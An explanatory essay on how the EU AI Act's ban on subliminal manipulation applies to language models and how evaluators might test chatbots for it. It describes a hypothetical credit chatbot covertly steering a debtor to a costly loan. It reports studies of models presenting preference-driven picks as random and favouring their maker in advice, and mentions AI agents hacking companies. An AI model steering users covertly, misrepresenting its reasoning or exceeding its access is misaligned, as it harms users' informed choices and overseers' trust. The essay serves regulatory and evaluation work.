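# Turning the legal ban on subliminal influence into tests for language models

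## What does the law prohibit?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of its provisions set duties for companies that build or use AI systems, but Article 5 bans some practices outright, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet. The first ban, Article 5(1)(a), concerns harmful manipulation. It covers AI systems that deploy "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness", a phrase the Act does not define. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025.

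Subliminal influence is usually pictured as an image flashed on a screen too briefly to see, but many AI systems in daily use produce text. A language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text and writes new text piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of what came before. A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a product built around a language model. An evaluation is a test in which evaluators give the model a set of tasks or conversations and score its answers by rules they set beforehand. Some evaluations also measure how the answers affect human participants. Whether an evaluation could detect a breach of Article 5(1)(a) depends on what the article requires, which is considerably more than the use of a suspicious technique.

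### The text and its four conditions

The main guide to the article is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which the Commission, the EU's executive body, published on 4 February 2025. The guidelines bind nobody. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with final authority. The February text was an approved draft; BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), an entry in an Italian legal database, dates the formal adoption to July of that year. In the February text the Commission breaks the article into four conditions, all of which must hold at once:

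1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the aim, or merely the effect, of "materially distorting the behaviour" of an individual or group. They do this by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so that people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
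4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A plausible causal link must connect the last three conditions, from the technique to the distorted decision and from that decision to the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a commentary on the guidelines, effectively treats this link as a fifth condition.

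The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 was much narrower. It covered only subliminal techniques used in order to distort behaviour, and only physical or psychological harm. Commission officials presenting the proposal gave the example of an inaudible sound, played in truck drivers' cabs, that pushes them to drive for longer than is safe. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, lawmakers added manipulative and deceptive techniques and financial harm during the negotiations, and extended the ban to unintended distortion.

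The term "subliminal techniques" is older than the AI Act. *Prohibited AI practices* (Radel-Cormann, 2025) cites Article 9 of the Audiovisual Media Services Directive, the EU's law on television and video services, which bans such techniques in advertising and other commercial communications. A broadcaster breaks that rule by using the technique, whether or not anyone is harmed. Under the AI Act, using the technique is only one of four conditions, so a chatbot could influence people subliminally without breaching Article 5(1)(a), provided the influence was slight or harmless.

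### Technique and intent

A technique meets the second condition if it is subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. According to the European Commission, deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. Purposefully manipulative techniques are designed to undermine a person's free choice, or objectively aim to do so, typically by exploiting cognitive biases or psychological weaknesses. The categories overlap, since a manipulative technique that works outside awareness may also be subliminal. The scope of "subliminal" is contested. A narrow reading requires that the person not perceive the stimulus itself, while a broad one requires only that they be unaware of the influence.

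For many chatbots, a regulator would not have to settle that question. A chatbot that lies about an interest rate is deceptive, which meets the second condition. The meaning of "subliminal" matters when every sentence is true and the influence lies in what the answer puts first, repeats or leaves out. Even then, a regulator could allege deception, because the Court of Justice has held in consumer cases that a trader can mislead consumers by the way it presents accurate information.

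An effect alone satisfies the third condition, whether or not anyone intended it. The AI Act's *Recital 29*, part of the explanatory preamble that courts use to interpret the articles, adds that the provider or deployer need not intend the harm either. A provider develops a system and puts it on the market, and a deployer uses it professionally. The Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot whose maker wants it to promote healthy habits, but which exploits some users' vulnerabilities and persuades them to do dangerous amounts of exercise. If those users predictably follow the advice and suffer harm such as a heart attack, the maker's good intentions are no defence. The Commission also notes that a model can learn manipulative techniques unintentionally from its training data, or from training that uses human ratings of its answers as the reward.

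The word "purposefully" is hard to reconcile with this. The Commission resolves the problem by looking for purpose in the system's behaviour as well as in its makers' minds, and by exempting "merely incidental" manipulation if the provider took suitable precautions against significant harm. The law does not put "purposefully" before "subliminal", so on the plain wording a subliminal technique needs no purpose. The category may therefore cover cases that the other two do not, even though they are so broad. This argument rests on grammar, and no court has ruled on it.

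### Material distortion and significant harm

The third condition, appreciable impairment, sets a fairly high bar. The European Commission defines it as a substantial reduction in a person's ability to make informed and autonomous decisions, which excludes minor or negligible influence. To make an informed decision, a person must know the available options and the risks and benefits of each. The Commission says they should also understand how the AI system might affect their own behaviour. Taken literally, this last requirement is demanding, because someone who knows every fact about two loans but doesn't know that the chatbot is pushing one of them would still lack some of the knowledge needed for an informed decision.

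For the rest, the Commission draws on consumer law, chiefly the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. Under one borrowed rule that matters to test designers, an authority only has to show that a technique was likely to change decisions, not that it changed a particular person's decision. The authority can rely on the circumstances, existing scientific methods and information about the system's real-life effects. Experimental results could plainly count as evidence of that kind.

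The other is the benchmark of the average person. In consumer law the average consumer is someone "reasonably well informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". Courts apply this standard by judgement, and a claimant does not have to show that some percentage of people would have fallen for the practice. In *Compass Banca*, a judgment of November 2024, the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair the average consumer's decisions. The Commission's benchmark for the AI Act is the average member of the group that the system affects. It allows authorities to look at specific individuals instead where the average is uninformative, for example where a system tailors its messages to each user. Chatbots do that routinely, so the exception could apply to them in most cases.

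Significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The Act sets no threshold in euros or days of illness. The Commission suggests weighing how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, how its effects add up over time, and whether it is reversible. Bruises and passing discomfort are not significant harm. Harm to children may count as significant where the same harm to adults would not. Under Recital 29, it may not be possible to assume an intention to distort behaviour if the distortion results from outside factors that the provider or deployer could not reasonably foresee or mitigate. The recital also states that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

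### A chatbot and a ruinous loan

Suppose a credit company runs an advice chatbot built on a language model licensed from another firm. A user asks how to clear €10,000 of debts. Over several messages, the chatbot steers the user towards the company's own loan, at 5 per cent interest a month over five years. Steering here means a deliberate or learned tendency of a model's answers to favour one choice. The user signs, and must now repay about €528 a month, or €31,700 in total. A bank would have lent this user the same sum at 10 per cent a year, for about €212 a month, or €12,750 in total, but the chatbot never mentioned that option.

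The company uses an AI system in its business in the EU, so it meets the first condition and the ban applies to it. The firm that supplied the model may also have duties, since the Commission expects providers of general-purpose systems to build in safeguards against foreseeable manipulation.

The second depends on how the steering worked. If the chatbot gave the rate as 5 per cent a year, it deceived the user. If it detected signs of panic in the messages and pressed harder because of them, it probably manipulated the user. If it said nothing false and merely described the company's loan first, warmly and at length, the case may depend on whether that counts as subliminal. A made-up figure may be treated differently, because the Commission accepts that a model which incidentally produces false information may not be using a deceptive technique, particularly if the provider has warned users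 and limited the errors. The Commission does not extend this leniency to sensitive contexts where serious harm is likely, such as health, education and elections. Debt advice would probably be treated the same way.

The next question is whether the chatbot distorted the user's decision. It is hard to imagine a reasonably observant borrower who saw both totals choosing a loan that was €19,000 more expensive, so the chatbot's contribution was probably material. The answer would change if the chatbot had set out both offers clearly and disclosed that it favoured its owner's product, and the user had chosen the expensive loan because the money would arrive that afternoon. That decision would be bad but arguably informed. The effect is enough for the ban to apply, even if the company never asked for steering and the model learned it from being rewarded for completed sales.

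The fourth condition is harm. An extra €19,000 over five years is severe and hard to reverse for someone already in debt. If the same technique had moved the same user to a loan that cost €40 more, this condition would not be met and the prohibition would not apply, though consumer law might. The causal link could also be missing. A user who took a fairly priced loan on the chatbot's advice, lost a job the next month and defaulted has suffered real financial harm, but because of the job loss.

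### Enforcement

Breaches of Article 5 carry the highest fines in the Act, up to €35 million or, for a company, up to 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission concludes that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because these penalties are so severe. This is a reason to be cautious about defining "subliminal" broadly.

National market surveillance authorities, which are part of the EU's product-safety system, were originally to enforce the bans for everyone except the EU's own institutions, which answer to the European Data Protection Supervisor. Any affected person can complain to the national authorities. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, left the wording of Article 5(1)(a) unchanged but gave the AI Office, a part of the Commission, sole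 responsibility for two groups of systems. The first group consists of systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, with some exceptions, including one for certain systems from financial institutions. The second consists of systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services.

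ChatGPT belongs in the first group, since OpenAI makes both the model and the product. It probably belongs in the second as well. BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) reported on 31 August that the EU had added it to a list of services under closer supervision. A national authority would ordinarily supervise the credit company's chatbot, which runs on another firm's model. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can order companies to provide access and explain how a system works. It can also appoint outside experts, demand changes and impose fines. Either side in a case could therefore use an evaluation as evidence.

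Also that summer, on 2 August 2026, the authorities began to enforce the prohibitions, and chatbots had to start telling users that they were dealing with an AI, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). McNeil (2026) reported in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* that the AI Office took on 38 more staff for its new work.

The AI Office's first steps concerned other matters. On 24 August it sent formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) describes these as the first of their kind. By October the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked other companies, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Member states compared their experience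 with the prohibited practices at a meeting on 18 November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the meeting without mentioning any case about manipulation. No authority or court is known to have applied Article 5(1)(a) to a chatbot by early December 2026. The AI Office has to publish its findings of non-compliance, so a finding by the Office would probably be known, but a national investigation still under way might not be public.

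## What can "beyond a person's consciousness" mean?

Anyone testing a chatbot against the phrase "beyond a person's consciousness" has to choose between a narrow and a broad reading. On the narrow reading, the person must be unaware of the stimulus itself, such as a word, an image or a sound, while on the broad reading it is enough that they are unaware of its influence. The choice matters a great deal for a system that writes text, because its users can normally see every word.

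### The narrow reading

*What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers mostly at Imperial College London, with funding from Huawei, gives the fullest comparison. Under its Narrow Definition, a subliminal technique aims to influence behaviour through a stimulus that the person remains unaware of. The paper describes one experiment that fits this definition exactly. Sensors measured how much energy a car was using, and faint vibrations in the seat and seatbelt conveyed this to the driver. The data suggested that people drove more economically on the routes with vibrations, including people who reported noticing nothing.

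The narrow reading matches how cognitive scientists use the word "subliminal". In *Regulating AI*, Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann (2023) use psychology and behavioural economics to interpret Article 5, and they too define subliminal techniques by stimuli below a person's threshold of perception. This reading also limits the scope of the ban, in line with the Commission's view that prohibitions with such heavy fines should be interpreted narrowly.

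Bermúdez and colleagues reject this reading on scientific, ethical and legal grounds. The scientific objection is that unperceived stimuli have weak and very brief effects, if any, and seem to trigger only actions that people already intend. Whether someone perceives a stimulus also varies with the person, with tiredness and distraction, and with how sure people need to be before they report having seen something. These are problems for anyone who has to prove a case, but they don't show that the word means something else, because a legislature can ban something that is rare and hard to detect.

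The ethical objection to the narrow reading is stronger, because most of the influence that worries ethicists works through things people can see. Uber sent drivers who were about to stop work messages such as "You are $6 away from making $40 in net earnings", which made logging off feel like a loss. In one experiment, a make-up retailer matched its advertising slogans to the predicted personality of Facebook users and sold 50 per cent more to those who saw a matching advert, although other researchers have questioned the method. In another, from 2014, experimenters shifted voting preferences by more than 20 per cent by changing the order of the same 30 search results, and many participants noticed nothing wrong. The narrow reading covers none of these cases, because the people affected saw the messages, slogans and search results.

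The legal objection is weaker now than when it was made. Bermúdez and colleagues worked from a draft of November 2022, in which Article 5(1)(a) banned only subliminal techniques. The explanatory recital in that draft mentioned stimuli that people cannot perceive "or other subliminal techniques" that impair their autonomy without their awareness, so imperceptible stimuli were plainly just one kind of subliminal technique. In the Act as adopted, the corresponding words of recital 29 are "or other manipulative or deceptive techniques". The final recital therefore links "subliminal" to what people cannot perceive, and covers other unnoticed influence under manipulation and deception. It looks as if the legislators saw how little a narrow ban would cover and added two categories, leaving the original one as it was.

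### The broad reading

Bermúdez and colleagues derive their alternative from an account of personal autonomy. An autonomous person has values and beliefs that are authentically their own, and can guide their actions by them. People who are acting against their values can try to correct themselves only if they notice, and even then they may fail. Anyone who sets out to influence others should therefore give them the chance to understand what is happening.

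Under the resulting Broad Definition, a technique is subliminal if it aims to influence people in ways that are likely to leave them unaware of the influence attempt, of how the influence works, or of its effects on their decisions, values or beliefs. The credit company's chatbot, which steers a debtor towards the company's own expensive loan, could meet each of the three clauses:

- **Unaware of the attempt.** The user takes the chatbot for a neutral adviser and doesn't realise that it favours one loan.
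- **Unaware of how it works.** The user knows that the chatbot is there to sell, but not that it does so by describing the company's loan first and at greater length.
- **Unaware of the effects.** The user knows both of these things and still believes that they made no difference to the choice.

Any one of these is enough, because the clauses are joined by "or". Elsewhere in the paper, Bermúdez and colleagues are less clear. They write that a visible stimulus can count "as long as its methods and its effects on behavior are not conscious", which would require a technique to hide both. But in their own example, people may know that an advert is trying to influence them, and even that it has succeeded, without knowing that the advertiser chose it to suit their personality. They count this as subliminal, so they evidently mean "or", and this causes much of the trouble with the broad reading.

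They set four requirements for a useful definition. It should fit the legal text, cover all or most of the ethical concerns behind the ban, avoid excessive administrative and regulatory burdens, and give practical guidance to people who build and manage AI systems. Covering the concerns can conflict with limiting the burdens, since a definition that included harmless influence would oblige companies to investigate every product that affects a user's decisions. The Broad Definition covers the concerns best. It fit the legal text well in 2023 but fits less well now that the recital has changed.

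For practical guidance they offer a decision tree, which works as follows:

1. Ask whether the system influences human decisions in predictable ways. If it doesn't, the question of subliminal techniques does not arise.
2. Check separately whether users tend to be unaware of the influence attempt, of how it works, or of its effects.
3. If any check is positive, ask whether the technique significantly reduces people's ability to form their own values or to act on them.
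4. If it does, assess whether this raises the risk of harm to them or to anyone else whom their behaviour affects.

Even if a technique does not impair autonomy, the company should monitor the system throughout its life, because the technique's effect may change as people use the system. The records can serve as evidence of due diligence.

The tree gives a designer questions to ask but no method for answering them. Someone checking the loan chatbot would get stuck at the second step, because there is no agreed way to tell whether borrowers notice the tilt or what they would have to say to show that they did. Bermúdez and colleagues acknowledge the gap and call for "subliminality measures" for each clause. They present their definition as a guide for ethically ambitious designers and expressly not as a standard for legal compliance.

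### The Commission's version

The broad reading appeared in the Commission's guidelines less than two years later. Under paragraph 65, a subliminal technique must be capable of influencing behaviour while the person "remains unaware of such influence, how it works, or its effects" on decisions or on the formation of values and opinions. This wording nearly repeats Bermúdez and colleagues' three clauses, in the same order and with the same "or", though the Commission does not cite them there. However, Bermúdez and colleagues refer to techniques that "aim at" influence, whereas the Commission requires only that a technique be capable of it. This difference could matter for language models, because a chatbot that learned to steer people during training, without anyone intending it, fits the Commission's wording more easily.

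Read alone, the examples that follow suggest that the Commission chose the narrow reading. Five of the seven involve stimuli that people do not consciously perceive: images or text flashed during a video, quiet or masked speech, faint touches, signals outside the range of the senses, and pictures hidden inside other pictures. The other two are misdirection, in which a system draws attention to some content so that the person misses other content, and "temporal manipulation", in which it alters people's sense of how much time has passed, making them impatient or dependent. Both can work entirely through things that people see and hear. Misdirection is the easiest to imagine in text. For instance, a chatbot might dwell on how quickly a loan will arrive, and the borrower might skim past the interest rate.

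Other passages are mixed too. In the Commission's example of a chatbot designed to use subliminal messages, the chatbot flashes brief visual cues and plays inaudible signals. The Commission also imagines a language course that uses subliminal techniques openly and with the learner's informed consent, and says this is not manipulative. This makes most sense on the narrow reading, since people can agree to receive stimuli they will not perceive. On the broad reading, a learner who knows about the techniques, how they work and their purpose is no longer unaware of much.

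In paragraph 64, the Commission writes that subliminal techniques operate "beyond (below or above) the threshold of conscious awareness". The word "above" seems to contradict "subliminal", because a stimulus below the threshold is too weak or too brief for people to notice, while they do notice one above it, which psychologists call supraliminal. The Commission may mean that people can notice a stimulus without noticing its influence. That would be the broad reading, and it agrees with paragraph 65. It is a better explanation than signals that exceed the range of the senses, such as a sound pitched too high to hear, because such a sound is still below the threshold of awareness. The phrase is weak evidence for the broad reading, however, because the Commission does not explain it and in paragraph 123 mentions only techniques that operate "below" the threshold.

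The Commission's general definition is broad, and a list of examples does not normally limit a definition. However, the final wording of recital 29 supports a narrower reading. The Court of Justice could adopt either.

### Three more views

Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, commented on the European Parliament's June 2023 version, which had already added manipulative and deceptive techniques to the ban. They adopt the Broad Definition because they think what matters is that people are unaware of the manipulation, whether or not they are aware of the stimulus. They would also extend the ban from behaviour to preferences. A system that learns what users like adjusts what it shows them, and this can change what they like. People might act on their changed preferences only much later, when nobody would connect the action with the system. The final article still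 refers to behaviour and decisions, but the Commission's account of impaired decision-making includes the formation of opinions and beliefs, which is closer to their proposal.

Franklin and colleagues take their definition of manipulation from earlier research. A system is manipulative if it acts as though it were pursuing an incentive to change a person, intentionally and covertly. An incentive exists if influencing people increases the system's reward in training. Intent requires a systematic pattern of behaviour that looks like planning towards an outcome, which excludes chance effects. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of the specific ways the system is trying to change them. This is almost the same as being unaware of how the influence works, so under these definitions the subliminal category mainly adds hidden influence for which nobody can show an incentive or intent.

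Zhong and colleagues took a more empirical approach. They searched for publications from 2013 to mid-2023, screened 51, and found three systematic reviews of subliminal techniques. The techniques that came up most often were flashing an image very briefly, masking one stimulus with another, and conceptual priming. In priming, exposure to one thing changes how a person later responds to another. In the best-known example of conceptual priming, people who had read words associated with old age reportedly walked more slowly afterwards, but other researchers could not reproduce the result.

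Zhong and colleagues define "subliminal" by the threshold of perception, and conceptual priming fits that definition badly. The participants in that experiment knew they were reading the words, but presumably did not notice the link between the words and their walking speed. The example therefore belongs under the broad reading, and it suggests that even specialists who use the perceptual definition find it hard to stay within it. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues knew of no concrete evidence that any AI system had used subliminal techniques to manipulate people. They thought that AI might make such techniques more effective by fitting the timing and content to each person and learning from the response.

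Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, asks which of these techniques a text chatbot could use. Krook rules out flashing and masking because the conversation is in ordinary text and users are consciously aware of it. That leaves only conceptual priming, which Krook expects would be very hard to prove, particularly as researchers doubt that subliminal techniques work at all.

Krook considers the real cases of a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot, and a British man who set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II with a crossbow after a chatbot had encouraged him. Both chatbots had promised the men that they would be together in an afterlife, and Krook suggests that such themes may have primed ideas of self-harm or violence. These are poor examples of hidden influence because, by Krook's account, the chatbots also encouraged the men openly.

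Users' awareness of the conversation settles the question only on the narrow reading. A borrower who reads every line of a chatbot's answer may still not know that it is biased, and Krook accepts that the Broad Definition may cover some conversations. Proof is difficult on either reading, and most difficult for a claimant who must show that a theme in the conversation changed what one particular person did. An authority that needs to show only a likely effect on the average member of a group has an easier task, because it can compare many people who used the system with many who did not.

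### Does the broad reading cover nearly all persuasion?

People seldom know how a message influences them. A parent who has a child vaccinated after reading a leaflet may not realise that one family's story persuaded them more than the statistics did. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone, 2026), a critique of psychological language in AI rules, cites work by Nisbett and Wilson from 1977 showing that people are unreliable judges of what caused their own behaviour. If a technique is subliminal whenever people are unaware of how it influences them, the leaflet uses one. So does almost any advice from a chatbot, since every answer has to put something first and readers may not notice how the order affects them.

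Bermúdez and colleagues foresaw the objection. They first note that many AI systems, such as those that compress video or manage energy use, have nothing to do with people's decisions. This is true but doesn't help with chatbots. They also stress the word "technique", which they take to mean a procedure that predictably produces its result. On this reading, a system that haphazardly leaves a few users unaware is not using a technique. This requirement is useful for testing language models, whose answers vary from one attempt to the next, because a tester would have to find the same slant across many conversations.

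Requiring predictability excludes accidental influence but not skilled persuasion. Health campaigners, for example, put a family's story in a leaflet because such stories work predictably. Bermúdez and colleagues also suggest that translation and credit-approval systems would mostly fall outside the definition, since their users are not predictably unaware of how the influence works. This is doubtful, because few borrowers could explain how a credit decision shapes what they do next. Bermúdez and colleagues are more convincing about systems whose makers refine a message through repeated A/B tests, showing different versions to different users and keeping whichever has the most effect. Training a chatbot on users' ratings of its answers is a fairly similar process.

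Their other defence is that a subliminal technique breaches the Act only if it also meets the conditions of material distortion and significant harm, and the vaccination leaflet meets neither. These conditions exclude many techniques from the ban. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, thought the harm condition in the first draft was so restrictive that the ban might have little practical effect.

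*The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026), a paper on undisclosed steering in language models, likewise concludes that such steering does not automatically breach Article 5. It adds that slight shifts in wording, each too small to visibly harm anyone, may add up at very large scale. The Commission's guidelines offer little protection against this, because they require the effects on individuals to be material and significant in each case.

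This defends the ban well, but the definition less well. If nearly every message counts as subliminal, then only distortion and harm separate lawful influence from unlawful. Companies would also have to examine all their persuasive systems for distortion and harm, which is the burden that Bermúdez and colleagues wanted to avoid. They also propose that "distortion" should cover impairment of autonomous decisions in general, not only informed ones, which would loosen the condition their defence relies on.

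The Commission says that lawful persuasion falls outside the ban. It describes persuasion as transparent, though it may appeal to emotion as well as reason. The system provides accurate information, explains its objectives and how it works, and helps people evaluate what they read. People know the system is trying to influence them and can freely accept or refuse. Manipulation is usually covert and tends to benefit the manipulator at the person's expense. Compliance with other laws, such as data protection law, makes it more likely that a practice is lawful persuasion.

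This protects a chatbot that states its purpose and sets out the alternatives. It protects everyday rhetoric less, since few persuaders explain how their messages work. A leaflet that openly recommends vaccination without explaining why it includes the family's story meets the standard only in part. The Commission's distinction therefore works well when people don't know that anyone is trying to influence them, but poorly when they know about the attempt and not how it works.

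In the same passage, the Commission says more helpfully that manipulation often leads people to decisions they might not have made "if they were fully aware of the influences at play". An evaluator could add this to the broad reading, so that unawareness counts only if awareness would have changed the decision. Most parents who learned why the story was in the leaflet would presumably still have the child vaccinated, but a debtor who learned that the chatbot favours its owner's loan might well ask what a bank would charge. This condition would exclude much harmless persuasion, and a researcher can test it by informing some people and not others. It would also exclude some nudges (changes in how options are presented that take none of them away), because, as Bermúdez and colleagues note, a nudge can still work on people who know about it.

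### Is the category redundant?

The Act covers influence of that kind elsewhere. Recital 29 extends the ban to manipulative and deceptive techniques that people notice but cannot control or resist. Franklin and colleagues give the example of a guilt trip, whose target may be fully aware of it. If the law covers both hidden and noticeable influence, it is fair to ask what a separate subliminal category is for.

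According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a paper on misleading AI output, the article prohibits manipulation only if it is intentional, subliminal and appreciably harmful. The wording does not support this reading, since it lists subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques as alternatives and covers unintended effects.

One argument against keeping subliminal techniques as a separate category is that they overlap with manipulation. Zhong and colleagues distinguish manipulation, which distorts how people reach a judgement, from deception, which gives them false information to judge by. Presenting a loan in a way that exploits a bias distorts how borrowers reach a judgement, whether or not they notice. An authority that could allege either manipulation or subliminal influence would probably choose manipulation, because it would not have to prove what borrowers were unaware of. Zhong and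 colleagues report that some researchers proposed deleting subliminal techniques from the article altogether because the evidence for them was so contradictory.

The structure of the sentence is also an argument for the narrow reading. Courts generally assume that legislators who use three terms mean three things. On the narrow reading they do, since flashed images and masked sounds are subliminal, while the other two terms cover influence that people can perceive. On the broad reading, "subliminal" also covers most manipulation and successful deception, because deception usually works only when people are unaware of it.

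The argument for keeping it is that the other categories leave some cases out. If everything the loan chatbot says is true and its tilt towards the company's loan is a by-product of training, both deception and purposeful manipulation are hard to establish. The Commission exempts incidental manipulation but has no similar exemption for subliminal techniques, so a tilt that borrowers predictably fail to notice might count only as subliminal.

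This advantage could be small. Lasser-Chere and colleagues observe that the verb "deploys", which applies to all three categories, suggests a strategic actor, much as "purposefully" does. They want regulators to ask instead what patterns of output a system produced and who configured it. Until someone rewrites the article that way, a company could argue that an accidental pattern in its system's output is not a technique that the system "deploys".

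The better, practical reason for a separate test is that an evaluator who measures only whether the chatbot changed people's choices cannot tell borrowers who missed its bias from borrowers who noticed it and gave in. A clear notice that the chatbot favours its owner's loan might be enough to protect those who missed the bias, but those who gave in already knew about it and would need the chatbot to stop pressing them.

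## What in a chatbot's text can a reader fail to notice?

In a typical laboratory experiment on subliminal influence, a word or image appears on a screen for tens of milliseconds before another image covers it. A chatbot's answer stays on the screen, so the user can reread it, copy it or show it to a friend. Almost nothing in an ordinary answer is subliminal on the narrow reading of Article 5(1)(a), but a good deal might be on the broad reading, because a user can still miss a pattern in the text, the motive behind it or something it leaves out.

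The table groups these features by what the reader is unaware of and gives the least evidence that would normally reveal each one. A comparison means checking the answers against those from another version of the system, or from the same system with a different prompt or user.

| Feature | What the reader is unaware of | What it takes to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | The stimulus itself | One answer, with software that lists every character |
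| Watermark in the choice of words | The pattern, though not the words | One long answer, but only with the secret key |
| Slight overuse of some words | The pattern | Many answers, and a figure for normal use |
| Order of options | How the influence works | Many answers to the same question |
| Framing | How the influence works | One answer if the reader has the source text, otherwise a comparison |
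| Omission | That anything is missing | One answer if the reader knows the subject, otherwise a comparison |
| Undisclosed sponsorship or instructions | The influence attempt | A comparison with the system without them |
| Tailoring to the user | That other people get different answers | A comparison between users |
| Drift over weeks | The effect on their own opinions | A comparison over time, and with people who did not use the system |

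### Hidden characters and patterns

In 2025, people discovered invisible characters in ChatGPT's output. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that OpenAI attributed them to a by-product of training. These characters are a poor match for a flashed image, which reaches the eye, because they give the reader nothing to process, consciously or unconsciously.

Watermarks are more common. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form. Anthropic does this partly with a watermark that it describes on a support page as "imperceptible". Its method is based on Google's SynthID-Text, which was introduced in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024). A language model normally gives each possible next token (a word or piece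 of a word) a probability and draws one at random. With the watermark, it draws several candidates and uses a secret key to score each one. It then chooses between them in a knockout tournament, where the candidate with the higher score wins each match. Anyone who holds the key can later check whether high-scoring tokens appear more often than they would in text without the watermark.

A reader without the key has no realistic chance of noticing the watermark, and even a detector with the key may miss it in a short passage. Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two models, with a detector set to flag 1 per cent of unmarked texts by mistake. It caught 39 per cent of marked prose passages at 200 tokens and 56 to 59 per cent at 400.

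The watermark therefore meets the narrow reading's requirement about perception. It is still not a subliminal technique, because the key's scores are effectively random and favour no product or opinion. If the scores depended on what the words mean, the same method could push readers towards a conclusion.

In "subliminal learning", which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, one language model passes a trait, such as a fondness for cats, to another through training data as plain as lists of numbers. This is a different phenomenon from subliminal influence on people, since no human is influenced. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect was fragile and disappeared when they retrained the whole model instead of a small add-on.

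Some patterns in word choice can be detected without a key, but only in a large enough sample of text. The best-known example is "delve", which language models use far more than people do. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) measures such patterns by counting how often a word occurs per million words and comparing the rates of two versions of a model. A reader can't detect the pattern from one "delve" in one answer. Overusing "delve" is probably harmless, but a slight preference for "flexible" over "expensive" in descriptions of a loan would be just as hard to notice.

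### Order, framing and omission

A reader can see which option a chatbot lists first but may not realise that it always lists that option first. Participants in *Large Language Models as Information Sources* (2025) noted that a list can suggest a ranking even where none was intended. Testers can detect a fixed order by collecting many answers from a single system, since two equally good loans, for example, should each come first about half the time.

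Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, used this logic to test choices that were supposed to be random. They asked models to pick one of two leisure activities for a group of friends, ignoring any preferences. Across 100 activities, the rate at which GPT-5.5 picked an activity correlated at 0.82 with the score it gave that activity when asked what it preferred. The models mostly presented their picks as random, and any single pick was consistent with that.

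Framing has no expected rate to compare against, since nobody knows how favourably a neutral adviser would describe a loan. But when a chatbot summarises a document, the summary's framing can be compared with the document's. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) measures framing this way. Users could make the same comparison, but they usually ask for a summary to avoid reading the original.

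When there is no source to check an answer against, an evaluator can change one detail of the question and see how the answer changes. In another of Betley and colleagues' tests, a user with an interesting job has been offered a better-paid but duller one. The user asks only for research papers on whether interesting work matters, with short summaries. The researchers varied which companies the user was choosing between. According to one paper, employees can reshape a dull job into a meaningful one, which is a reason to accept the offer. Claude Fable 5 cited that paper in 50 per cent of answers when Anthropic, its maker, was offering the job, and in 15 per cent when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. It also described the paper as more favourable to moving when Anthropic was making the offer, with an average score of 60 out of 100 against 53.

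Each of these answers could be accurate and useful. In a hundred answers about an Anthropic offer, about 35 more would cite the paper than in a hundred about leaving Anthropic, but nobody could tell which 35. Claude Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in 55 per cent of its answers when Anthropic made the offer, while most other models almost never did. OpenAI's models showed no such bias on this test, but the results can't be used to rank the companies, because Betley and colleagues developed their tests mainly on Claude models.

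The missing citations are also a case of omission, which fits the idea of a subliminal stimulus worst of all, because a sentence the chatbot never wrote is not a stimulus. Yet omission can have large effects. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) asked 1,261 people in the United States whether a school that was running out of water should merge with another. A control group read three arguments for merging, three against and one neutral point. Two other groups each read the neutral point and only one side's arguments.

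People who had read half the arguments rated their information just as adequate as the control group did, felt just as competent to decide, and were slightly more confident. In the control group, 55 per cent recommended merging. Reading only the arguments for merging raised that share by 33 percentage points, and reading only the arguments against lowered it by 32. When some participants then read the missing arguments, most kept their first recommendation, but enough changed their minds to bring the overall result close to the control group's. The decision was hypothetical and the article did not come from a chatbot, but there is little reason to think a chatbot's omissions would be easier to spot.

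Omissions can cause serious harm. *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), which examines chatbots' answers about mental health, describes omission as a "silent" failure. An answer can be coherent and kind but leave out what to do in a crisis, and a distressed reader is unlikely to notice.

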